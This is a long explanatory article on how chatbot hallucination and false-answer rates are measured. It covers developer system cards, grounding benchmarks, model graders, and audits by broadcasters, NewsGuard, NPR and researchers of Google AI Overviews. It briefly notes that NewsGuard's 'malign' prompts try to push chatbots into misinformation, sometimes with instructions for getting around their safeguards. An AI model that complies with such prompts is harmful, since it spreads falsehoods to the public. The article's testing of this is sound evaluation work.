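GPT-5 Thinking appears in both tables. Between August and December, its share of wrong claims fell by three-quarters, while its share of responses with a major error rose by half. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so the model may have changed a little, but an update is unlikely to have moved the two rates so far in opposite directions. The prompts, the grader or the meaning of "major" probably changed. These rates are useful for comparing models within one table, but not for measuring progress between system cards.

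Readers can draw different conclusions even from the same table. Aigazine described a drop in hallucinations of roughly 30 to 40 percent, while OpenAI's card describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as on par with or slightly better than its predecessors.

Web access substantially reduces errors. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that relies on Mashable's reporting, reports an error rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and a lower rate with browsing. The 5.8% in the table is therefore probably the rate with web access. If so, searching eliminated nearly half of the bad responses. OpenAI also examined five subjects separately, including law, finance and current events, and found error rates below 1% in each when the model could browse. These are presumably shares of claims, since the share of responses with a major error was several times higher.

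The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a different test of OpenAI's flagship model. The test uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and checks whether Astra makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both counts. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The test therefore doesn't measure how often Astra's users get a false answer.

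Outsiders can't rerun tests on private conversations, so they depend heavily on how well the developer describes the tests. Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that Astra's card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations. OpenAI's announcement also noted that the scores it reported were the best achieved at any effort setting, and a user may not get that setting.

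### Checking an answer against a supplied document

Other tests measure only grounding, which is whether a given source supports the response, so they don't have to settle what is true in the world. In FACTS Grounding, which Google researchers published in January 2025, a model receives a document of up to about 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), a request such as summarising it, and an instruction to use only that document. Model graders first reject responses that don't properly address the request, so a model can't pass by copying out one safe sentence. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response, and a single unsupported claim fails it. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over three graders from different companies. The best model in the launch results scored about 84%.

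Vectara, a company that sells search and retrieval software, runs a leaderboard with a simpler procedure. Vectara asks models to summarise documents, then uses a small classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, to judge whether each summary is consistent with its source. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged inconsistent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers this leaderboard alongside AA-Omniscience in its section on factuality.

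Suppose a document says that a firm may cut 200 jobs. A summary that says the firm will cut 200 jobs should fail, and so should one that adds that the firm is based in Leeds, which is true but not in the document.

The results depend heavily on the documents. In early versions of Vectara's test, which used short news articles, the best models had hallucination rates of around 1%. Late in 2025 the company switched to longer and harder documents, and several leading reasoning models then had rates above 10%. Each figure applies only to the documents tested, though news stories often quote such figures as a model's overall hallucination rate.

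Grounding matters most in work where people rely on a specific set of documents. Artificial Analysis now includes it in a test of legal work based on 120 private tasks from the legal software company Harvey. Three graders mark each piece of work against a list of requirements and check it against the source documents. Work that meets every requirement but contains a material hallucination gets no credit.

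The weakness of all these tests is that the document may be wrong, as the April Fool's post about bees was.

### How well do model graders agree with people?

Almost every score above depends on a model to grade the responses. Grading is easiest when there is a short answer key. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that SimpleQA's grader had marked, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with its grade on two.

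In the same study, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions to test the answer key. The grader marked 56 of these answers incorrect, but the researchers found that 15 of the 56 were right. Although the grader made few mistakes overall, they accounted for 27% of the errors it reported.

This problem gets worse as models improve. If 1% of a model's claims are false and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the true ones, the measured error rate is about 2%, double the real rate. A grader that misses false claims lowers the measured rate. OpenAI's rates of around 1% are low enough for such mistakes to matter, and OpenAI doesn't say in its description of the test how often the grader agrees with people.

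To find responses that are hard to grade consistently, Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark each response ten times, then read those whose grades varied most. One question asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The reference answer was 200, and a model answered that she could classify three per minute, or 180 per hour. The grader was also inconsistent about responses that added information, suggested that the subject might not exist, or hedged without quite refusing. The researchers rewrote the grader's instructions so that a response listing several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted. Otherwise, a model could benefit from listing guesses until one was right.

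Long answers are harder to grade. SAFE, an automated grader, agreed with human annotators on only 72% of about 16,000 claims. But when its designers re-examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. The annotators were crowd workers with limited time, and their judgements were a poor standard in such cases.

Graders may also favour particular models. FACTS Grounding found that graders tended to rate responses from their own model family more highly, so it averages scores from three graders. Jackson and colleagues tested several candidate graders and chose a Gemini model because its grades most closely matched human grading. The models it now grades include Gemini models. Any bias probably has little effect when the grader only has to compare a date with an answer key. It could have more effect when the grader searches the web and weighs what it finds, and such a grader can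 also be misled by the same data voids as the chatbot it is checking.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, because 28 of the 1,000 questions that the third annotator answered had real problems. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for a distance without specifying driving or flying, and some had reputable sources that contradicted each other.

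Haas and colleagues found a higher proportion. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, they discarded 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. The first estimate could still be right, because at each earlier step they had preferred questions that leading models answered incorrectly. A well-informed model will be marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong, so selecting for difficult questions also selects for mistakes in the key.

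These faults noticeably affect scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as the researchers removed disputed questions and allowed a margin of error on numbers, even though the model hadn't changed. It then fell to 55.6% when they kept only the 1,000 hardest questions.

The margins allow some wrong answers to count as correct. Asked for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, a model answered 2,111,532 and attributed the figure to an official source. The answer key lists 2,111,578. The old grader marked the answer incorrect, but the new one accepts it because it is well within 5%. That is reasonable for testing whether a model roughly knows a number, but a reader who copied the figure into an article would publish an error.

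Test questions can also leak into training data, so that a model gives the right answers without knowing the subject any better. Artificial Analysis guards against this by publishing some of its questions and keeping the rest private. Across 86 models tested in October 2026, scores on the two parts were almost perfectly correlated (0.991), and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions. Models that had memorised the public questions should have done better on them, so this is good evidence that publication has not inflated the scores so far. The comparison wouldn't reveal a leak that affected both parts equally, or training aimed at the kind of question the test uses. SimpleQA is more exposed to leaks, because all its questions are public and Wikipedia is a source for about 80% of them.

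### What the answers leave out

A model can make fewer errors by stating less. In OpenAI's 2025 chart, the main GPT-5 model had a lower error rate than GPT-4o (9.6% versus 12.9%) but also made fewer correct claims per response (5.9 versus 6.8). The chart doesn't show whether the missing claims were padding or something the user needed. SAFE's recall has the same limitation, because it counts supported facts regardless of their importance.

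To detect an omission, a test needs a list of what a good answer should include. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, uses lists written by physicians. Such lists tend to reward long answers because they can cover more points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the adjustment lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

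Tests like these can find faults that an error rate would miss. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a set of software questions because it was more likely to omit key facts, although its overall score across many benchmarks had risen. But whoever writes the test has to anticipate each omission. The incomplete account of the supplement trial would lose marks only if the test asked about the dummy pill.

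## How often do chatbots in public use give false or unsupported answers?

Outsiders can't see a representative sample of people's conversations with chatbots, so they ask the public products questions and judge the answers. The failure rates from these audits vary widely, even for the same answers: two of the rates, 11% and 58%, come from the same set of AI Overviews.

### News answers judged by journalists

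One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and were not chosen to be difficult. Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which an ordinary user would probably not add. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the blocks for the test.

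In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, separation of fact from opinion, context, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists found at least one significant issue of some kind in 45% of the answers, and at least a minor issue in 81%.

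The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* makes the 45% of answers with a significant issue sound like an error rate. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy and 14% for context. A correct answer can still fail on sourcing if the cited page doesn't support it or if it cites nothing.

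The table gives the published counts for each chatbot. Its column for factual errors leaves out misquotations, which the journalists rated separately.

| Chatbot | Significant factual errors | Significant sourcing issues | Significant lack of context | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 20% | 24% | 10% | 36% |
| Copilot | 18% | 15% | 23% | 37% |
| Gemini | 14% | 72% | 13% | 76% |
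| Perplexity | 16% | 15% | 10% | 30% |

Gemini performed by far the worst overall but made the fewest serious factual errors. When misquotations are included, all four chatbots had error rates between 18% and 22%. Gemini's answers were about as likely to be right as the others', but users would have had much more trouble confirming that they were.

Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope in answers to at least one broadcaster, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. In response to the BBC, Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity's answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham included three quotations, but two appear to be invented and one is altered. Of the 1,053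 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

Chatbots often accept false premises, but Gemini rejected a true one when asked about the two NASA astronauts who spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned. It replied that no astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film.

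The rate of significant issues varied widely by question. Leaving sourcing aside, it was 9% for the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup, 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" and 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?". Questions like the last two have no agreed answer, so the results partly reflect what public broadcasters regard as fair and complete. The broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the chatbots' names prevents favouritism between products, but a journalist could still be strict with all of them.

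The products have changed since the test, as the EBU and BBC acknowledge. The free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test and on a basic version of GPT-5 by the time the results came out in October 2025. In OpenAI's own chart from that August, GPT-4o's rate of major errors was close to the journalists' 20%, and the main GPT-5 model's rate was little more than half as high. The similar figures for GPT-4o may be a coincidence, because the questions and graders were different, but the journalists' figure for ChatGPT was probably out of date when it was published.

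The BBC had run a smaller audit of its own in December 2024, which allows a comparison over six months. Among BBC answers alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. Two changes in method complicate the comparison. The first round mostly used paid versions and the second used free ones, which should have made the second round look worse. But the second round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. The overall fall is too large to be chance, but the smaller fall in serious accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance with samples of this size. The clearer gains were in providing context and in separating fact from opinion.

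There seems to have been no later round. EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 figures. By then about 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news, up from 7% the year before.

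### Asking about known falsehoods

For its *AI False Claims Monitor*, NewsGuard tests chatbots on falsehoods that are already circulating. In each round, its analysts choose ten and put each one to every chatbot in three ways. An "innocent" prompt asks about the claim neutrally, and a "leading" prompt assumes that it is true and asks for details. A "malign" prompt tries to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. The analysts mark each answer as a debunk, a non-response or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with no more than a word of caution counts as misinformation.

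NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The rise looks less steady when other rounds of testing are included.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | No answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
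| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | over 28% | not published | not published |

Between August 2024 and August 2025, chatbots stopped declining to answer, so they both repeated and debunked more falsehoods. Falsehoods rose from 18% to 35% of all questions, but only from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35% of the questions the chatbots answered. NewsGuard's (2025) broader "fail rate", which also counts non-responses as failures, fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Whether chatbots got better or worse depends on how much harm a non-response does compared with a falsehood. For someone asking about a rumour, the falsehood is usually worse.

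The 20% figure comes from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), just one month before the 35% figure. The chatbots can't have become that much worse in a month, although GPT-5 came out in between and NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in August instead of eleven. More likely, the ten falsehoods used in August were harder. If every chatbot repeats one false claim on all three prompts, that claim alone adds 10 points to the rate, so which claims happen to be chosen can change the result nearly as much as a year of changes to the products.

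In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users misread flight-tracking data as proof that China had secretly flown a military cargo plane into Iran. Cargolux, the airline operating the flights, denied that any of its planes had entered Iranian airspace. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, report that six of eleven chatbots confirmed the story when NewsGuard asked about it six days after it appeared. The story had run on propaganda sites, but also in The Telegraph and on the Australian site News.com.au. This made the claim hard for chatbots, since even one that relied only on established newspapers could have got it wrong.

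Malign prompts also make it harder to tell how often honest users receive false answers. A chatbot that debunked every falsehood for innocent and leading users but obeyed every malign prompt would have a false-answer rate of 33%. NewsGuard doesn't usually publish results for each type of prompt, but its test of voice assistants gives some idea of the difference. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) reports how ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ responded to 20 false claims. ChatGPT and Gemini together repeated the claim in 27 of 120 answers, including 19 of the 40 answers to malign prompts. For innocent and leading prompts, they repeated it in 8 of 80 answers, or 10%. Alexa+ never repeated a claim, which Amazon attributed partly to its agreements with news organisations.

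NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the loaded prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some users have an agenda. That is a good reason to test such prompts. Leading prompts also belong in any study of innocent error, since a person can believe a rumour in good faith. But the 35% figure overstates the rate of non-deliberate misinformation, because it includes cases where a user asked for a falsehood and got one, and nobody was misled by accident.

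NewsGuard named the chatbots for the first time in its August 2025 round. Euronews (2025) lists rates of false answers of 57% for Inflection's Pi, 47% for Perplexity, 40% for ChatGPT, 17% for Gemini and 10% for Claude. Each chatbot answered only 30 prompts, so Claude's 10% was three answers. Gemini's rise from 7% the year before was from two false answers to five, which could easily be chance, whereas Perplexity went from none to 14. None of the ten companies replied to NewsGuard's request for comment, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). NewsGuard has an interest in the results because it supplies data that AI developers use as safeguards against false claims.

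The rate of over 28% comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), which covers eleven chatbots in January. It is lower than August 2025's rate and almost the same as June 2025's. Because the results vary so much from month to month, it is weak evidence of a trend.

### Would a search engine have done better?

To decide whether to avoid chatbots, users need to know how often they fail compared with the sources people would otherwise use. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes a July 2026 experiment in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each story, they asked one neutral and one leading question, 30 in all, and used no malign prompts.

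One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, when in fact Russia had shelled it. Every chatbot pointed out the mistake. On average, the chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. NPR called answers that did only some of this "muddled" and counted them as a kind of failure.

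NPR used a more lenient standard for both chatbots and search engines when comparing them. A chatbot failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all, and a page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often by this measure. This is good evidence in their favour, because a search page could pass with one sound article near the bottom that many users would never open.

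A chatbot's warning can be easy to miss. When asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point. The magazine had never published it, and the claim came from a fake video using its name. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's AI Overviews debunked the stories most of the time, Bing's summaries usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Overall, the summaries failed to challenge the stories more often than the ordinary links did, whereas chatbots with web access did better than the links.

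Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Google's first point somewhat weakens the three-quarters figure, which counts muddled answers as failures, but has less bearing on the comparison between products, which doesn't count them that way. Its second point is right about how often users meet these falsehoods, but doesn't affect the ranking because every product was asked the same questions. By the time NPR published, Google and Microsoft had changed how their products respond to some of the questions, so rerunning the same 30 would probably show an improvement that didn't extend to other falsehoods.

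### Google's summaries, claim by claim

Google describes AI Overviews as generally free of the hallucinations that affect other language models, because they draw on web pages. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this claim in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, their software entered 55,393 trending American searches into Google, most of them about sport and entertainment. Google returned an Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 64.7% of those worded as questions.

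A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each with the text of every page the Overview cited. It classified 89.0% of the claims as supported, including some that the pages backed only in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% divide as follows.

| Relation to the cited pages | Share of all claims | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
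| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
| The cited pages disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a film from 2024 (one page gives 2023) |

Only the contradicted claims, about a quarter of the unsupported ones, are likely to be false. Other unsupported claims may be true; the festival, for instance, might well sell tickets on AXS. Even a contradicted claim may be right, because the page may be mistaken. Supported claims can also be false, like the one about the bees, so the share of false claims could be higher than 11.0%.

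The figure probably overstates how many claims are unsupported, because the researchers couldn't collect posts from YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which Overviews often cite. Of the claims that were contradicted by the collected pages or missing from them, 60% came from Overviews that cited at least one such site. If the uncollected posts supported all of these claims that were missing from the collected pages, the unsupported share would fall to about 6.7%. Counting the contradicted claims as supported too would lower it to about 5.3%, but that is too generous because a supporting post wouldn't remove a contradiction on another cited page.

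Weather forecasts caused a similar problem. Google takes temperatures from live data, and the cited page had often changed by the time the software read it. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims appeared to be supported. Two annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 model verdicts they checked, but they worked from the same captured text, so they couldn't have found support that the software had failed to capture.

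In a reply that NPR published, Google said that Overviews sometimes combine information from several pages and may run extra searches to answer more than the user asked. Combining pages doesn't explain much of the missing support, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every page cited. The extra searches could explain some of it. If a fact came from a page that the Overview doesn't cite, it has a source that the reader can't see.

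### From claims to answers

People read whole answers, and a small error rate per claim can mean a large one per answer. An Overview in this study contained 12.9 claims on average. If each claim had an 11% chance of being unsupported, whatever happened to the others, the chance that all 13 claims in an answer were supported would be

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

so about 78% of Overviews would contain at least one unsupported claim. The same calculation for contradicted claims gives about 30%.

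Xu and colleagues found that 41.9% of Overviews were fully supported, so 58.1% had at least one unsupported claim. This share is lower than it would be if errors were scattered at random, mainly because errors cluster. If 143 unsupported claims were scattered at random among 100 answers of 13 claims each, about 78 answers would contain at least one, compared with 11 if the errors were packed together as tightly as possible. Real errors lie somewhere between, because whatever goes wrong with one claim often affects nearby claims too. When the software read a weather page a day late, for example, the temperature, wind speed and chance of rain could all be unsupported. In 64 Overviews, no claim had support. Differences in length also reduce the share a little, since a very short answer has few chances to include an error.

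The 30% figure for contradicted claims is also an upper limit, unless contradictions are spread more evenly than they would be by chance. It is still the more useful figure for someone worried about falsehoods. A reader of these Overviews would quite often have seen a statement that the links didn't support, and much less often one that the links contradicted.

### Health questions and physicians' criteria

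Support was highest in the health category, at 94.8% of claims, but this figure is based on only 74 Overviews. In a second audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) found much worse results. They entered 3,611 English questions from OpenAI's HealthBench into Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and received an Overview for 96.4% of them.

The researchers checked the citations with HallOumi, a small open classifier that assesses whether a text supports a statement. About half of the statements in the Overviews had a citation that the researchers could check, and HallOumi classified 47.1% of these as supported. It was stricter than human coders, so the researchers adjusted for its mistakes and estimated that 56.7% were supported, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of all statements made factual claims without a citation. One Overview advised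 a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. Overviews cited no source for 17.6% of the high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

Agnoli and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against HealthBench's physician-written criteria. In an earlier set of examples, this grader had agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another. The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. These scores make the Overviews look worse than they are, because only 11% of the lost accuracy points were for false statements and the rest were for omissions. The criteria were also written for chatbots that give longer answers.

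The physicians' warnings about specific mistakes are more informative. For 2,065 questions, they had named in advance at least one inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The Overview made such a claim in 22.2% of these cases. The rate was 28% even among Overviews that had passed a more general check for factual errors. However, Overviews sent users to emergency care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

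Agnoli and colleagues cite an earlier study of leading models in which nearly half of the answers to common health questions were misleading, incomplete or both. This figure includes incomplete answers, so, like the broadcasters' 45%, it can't be read as the share of false answers.

### Why two audits of the same product disagree

The earlier audit found support for 89% of claims, while Agnoli and colleagues' audit, six months later, found support for 47% of statements. Harder questions seem to explain little of this gap. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder, and they were certainly longer, at 44 words on average, but support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex, and leaving out the longer questions didn't change their main conclusions. The subject can't explain the gap either, since health was the best category in the earlier audit.

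The way the two audits measured support probably matters more. HallOumi classifies claims as supported or unsupported, while Grok could also accept a claim that the pages backed only vaguely. In an evaluation featured in The New York Times, the company behind HallOumi used the same classifier on different questions and found that 67% of statements in AI Overviews were supported, about halfway between the two audits' figures.

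The two teams also counted different things. An Overview in the health audit had 283 words and about seven statements, including headings, so a typical statement had roughly 40 words and probably contained several facts. If each fact has an 89% chance of being supported, a statement with three facts has about a 70% chance of being fully supported, and one with five has a 56% chance. Facts in one sentence aren't independent, so this only shows that the choice of unit could account for much of the gap. The treatment of unreadable pages has the opposite effect. The health researchers set a statement aside if its support might have been on a page they couldn't read, whereas the earlier team usually counted the claim as unsupported.

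AI Overviews stray from their sources more often if every detail of a sentence must appear on the linked page than if only the gist must, so neither figure is the single correct rate.

The health audit also found no relationship between how well an overview's statements were supported and how it scored on the physicians' accuracy and completeness criteria (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without any citations scored about the same as the others (40.4% and 39.2%). Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the cited pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus. The model may also answer mostly from memory, or write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

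The correlation may also be weak because the physicians mostly took off points for what an answer left out, while support is measured only on what it states. An Overview could have a good source for every sentence and still omit an important warning sign, so the correlation would probably be weak even if supported sentences were true more often than unsupported ones. Classifier errors would weaken it further. The result leaves open whether supported statements are more likely to be true, but it does show that users can't judge the overall quality of a medical answer by how well its citations support it.

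### Which figures can be compared?

Comparisons are safest within a single audit, where every product had the same questions and judges. The broadcasters' results suggest that Gemini had the worst sourcing in mid-2025, and NPR's suggest that chatbots handled propaganda better than search summaries did in July 2026. Across audits, similar numbers can mean different things. In NPR's audit, chatbots failed to debunk propaganda about a quarter of the time, and in NewsGuard's January audit, they repeated falsehoods in over 28% of answers. But NewsGuard included malign prompts and a wider range of chatbots, while NPR counted muddled answers as failures. Suzgun and colleagues recorded scores of up to 96% on multiple-choice news questions, but these don't contradict the broadcasters' 45% because they didn't measure sourcing or context.

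Journalists often combine such figures to claim that chatbots are getting worse or failing to improve. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) repeated citation scores from the Tow Center's test of early 2025 and added that the scores "have not improved". Its evidence was a newer study, reported by Bloomberg, in which four chatbots proved unreliable on news, including election news. That study asked different questions, so it can't show whether the Tow Center scores have changed, though it may be a good reason for voters to be careful.

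The best-established trend is that chatbots decline to answer much less often. In NewsGuard's audits, the share of questions they didn't answer fell from 31% to zero in a year. In the broadcasters' audits, refusals fell from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the second. The rates fell in both sets of audits even though they used different questions and judges.

Evidence conflicts on whether chatbots are making fewer errors. The BBC's two rounds of testing suggest improvement, while NewsGuard's results from two Augusts suggest deterioration. Neither result is secure, because the BBC changed both the versions it tested and the mix of stories, and NewsGuard's rate can move by 15 points in a month. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes, but they cover only that company's products. Settling the matter would require testing the same products at regular intervals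 with fresh questions of the same kind and judging the answers by the same rules each time. Each test would need enough questions that a few difficult stories couldn't swing the result.

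## Do professional fact-checkers catch what chatbots get wrong?

Auditors find chatbots' errors by asking them questions. Professional fact-checkers usually start from something a person has already said in public, and most chatbot answers never become public. The profession is also small. *2026 census*, the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count, found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026 (Ryan, 2026).

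### Following a wrong answer through the process

Two falsehoods show how the usual steps of fact-checking apply to chatbots. One is an AI-generated picture that circulated in 2026 after an accident on a Ryanair flight in which a passenger nearly went out of a window. The picture supposedly showed that window. In the other, a hypothetical case, a chatbot tells a woman in Newcastle that NHS prescriptions are free for everyone, which is true in Wales but not in England.

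Fact-checkers begin by monitoring what people post and publish. The British charity Full Fact (2025) uses software to watch for misinformation online, and fact-checkers in 40 countries have used its tools. For its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed 141 organisations that have signed its code of principles. When asked where the false or misleading content they dealt with came from, 78.1% named Meta's platforms, 59.9% named X and 59.1% named TikTok. The Ryanair picture would turn up in such places within hours, but there is "no post to flag", as Sadeghi puts it, when the answer about prescriptions appears only on one woman's screen.

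Messages on Meta's WhatsApp are private too, but a rumour there spreads because people forward it, so it has many chances to reach someone who will report it. The woman asked about prescriptions because she didn't know the answer, so she may not notice a mistake. The chatbot's answer will reach a fact-checker only if she doubts it and sends it in.

Fact-checkers then choose which claims to check, mainly by how many people have seen a claim and how much harm it could do. The Ryanair picture easily qualifies. The chatbot may have given thousands of people the same answer about prescriptions, but nobody outside the company can tell whether more than one person saw it, because there is no public count of views or shares.

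Fact-checkers next trace the claim to its origin, which often settles whether it is true. One clip that supposedly showed a large fire in Belfast was of a gas explosion in Russia. A chatbot's answer may include links that a checker can follow in the same way, but if the model answered from memory, there may be no earlier version to find. The prescription answer was probably based on accurate pages about Wales, but a checker couldn't establish that from the answer alone.

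Fact-checkers also ask the speaker for evidence. A politician can produce a source or withdraw the statement. A chatbot will respond when asked to justify an answer, but the response is newly generated text and may not explain how it produced the first answer. It may also give the right answer the second time. The chatbot's company can explain how its product works, but it never took a position on prescriptions and has no evidence to offer.

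Fact-checkers can easily reach a verdict here because the NHS publishes its charges. The network's code requires them to document their sources so that others can repeat the check. Anyone could check the prescription rule, but without a screenshot or a saved conversation, nobody could confirm that the chatbot had given the answer.

After publishing a verdict, some fact-checking organisations ask those who repeated the claim to correct it. In 2025 Full Fact investigated a claim that Britain had the world's twelfth-largest "female health gap" and obtained corrections from the libraries of both houses of Parliament, the Scottish government, The Lancet, the BMJ and others. Those bodies could amend the page for future readers. A chatbot company can change future answers, but users have already read the earlier ones. The change can also be very narrow. When NPR told Microsoft which questions its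 search summaries had failed, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing summaries for those questions.

The last step deals with repeats. Many fact-checkers tag their articles with ClaimReview, which Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*, describes as a system that identifies fact-checks in search results and apps. The tags help with claim matching, which means recognising that a new statement repeats one already checked. Social media platforms can then label each copy of a false post, but a chatbot's answer would have to be checked inside the product before the user saw it. NewsGuard sells data for this purpose under the name FAILSafe. It could help with the Ryanair picture, which has a published fact-check. It would probably miss the answer about prescriptions, because fact-checkers have had little reason to write about a mistake that no public figure has made.

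### How many answers are there for each fact-check?

The best public figure for ChatGPT is about 2.5 billion messages a day. Elfsight dates it to mid-2025, and Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists it as OpenAI's latest disclosure. The true number is probably well above that by now. Elfsight reports roughly 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) reports 1.2 billion active users in November. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it.

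Ryan's 2025 census counted about 38,000 articles tagged with ClaimReview in the first five months of that year, or roughly 250 a day. Some fact-checkers don't use the tag, so this is an undercount, but probably not a huge one. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) cites a 2021 estimate of about 110,000 fact-checks a year, or about 300 a day.

That makes about ten million ChatGPT messages for every fact-check. Many of those messages ask for a poem or some code, so a useful estimate also requires assumptions about the share of messages that receive a factual answer someone might rely on, and the share of those answers that contain a serious error. In OpenAI's own tests in late 2025, about 6% to 9% of responses from its reasoning models contained at least one major error. The table uses 2.5 billion messages and 250 fact-checks a day.

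| Messages that get a factual answer | Of these, seriously wrong | Wrong answers per day | Wrong answers per fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 250,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 12.5 million | 50,000 |
| 25% | 10% | 62.5 million | 250,000 |

The first row is almost certainly too low. *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts every question that sends ChatGPT to the web as a search-like query and puts the total at about a fifth of Google's search volume. OpenAI hasn't explained how it compared the two, but its claim is hard to reconcile with only one message in a hundred being a request for information. All three rows also exclude other chatbots and Google's AI Overviews.

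People say far more false things to each other than fact-checkers could ever examine, so a large ratio of falsehoods to fact-checks isn't unique to chatbots. Fact-checkers can cope with human falsehoods because a few rumours account for a great many views. For example, one article about the Ryanair picture can correct it for everyone who saw it.

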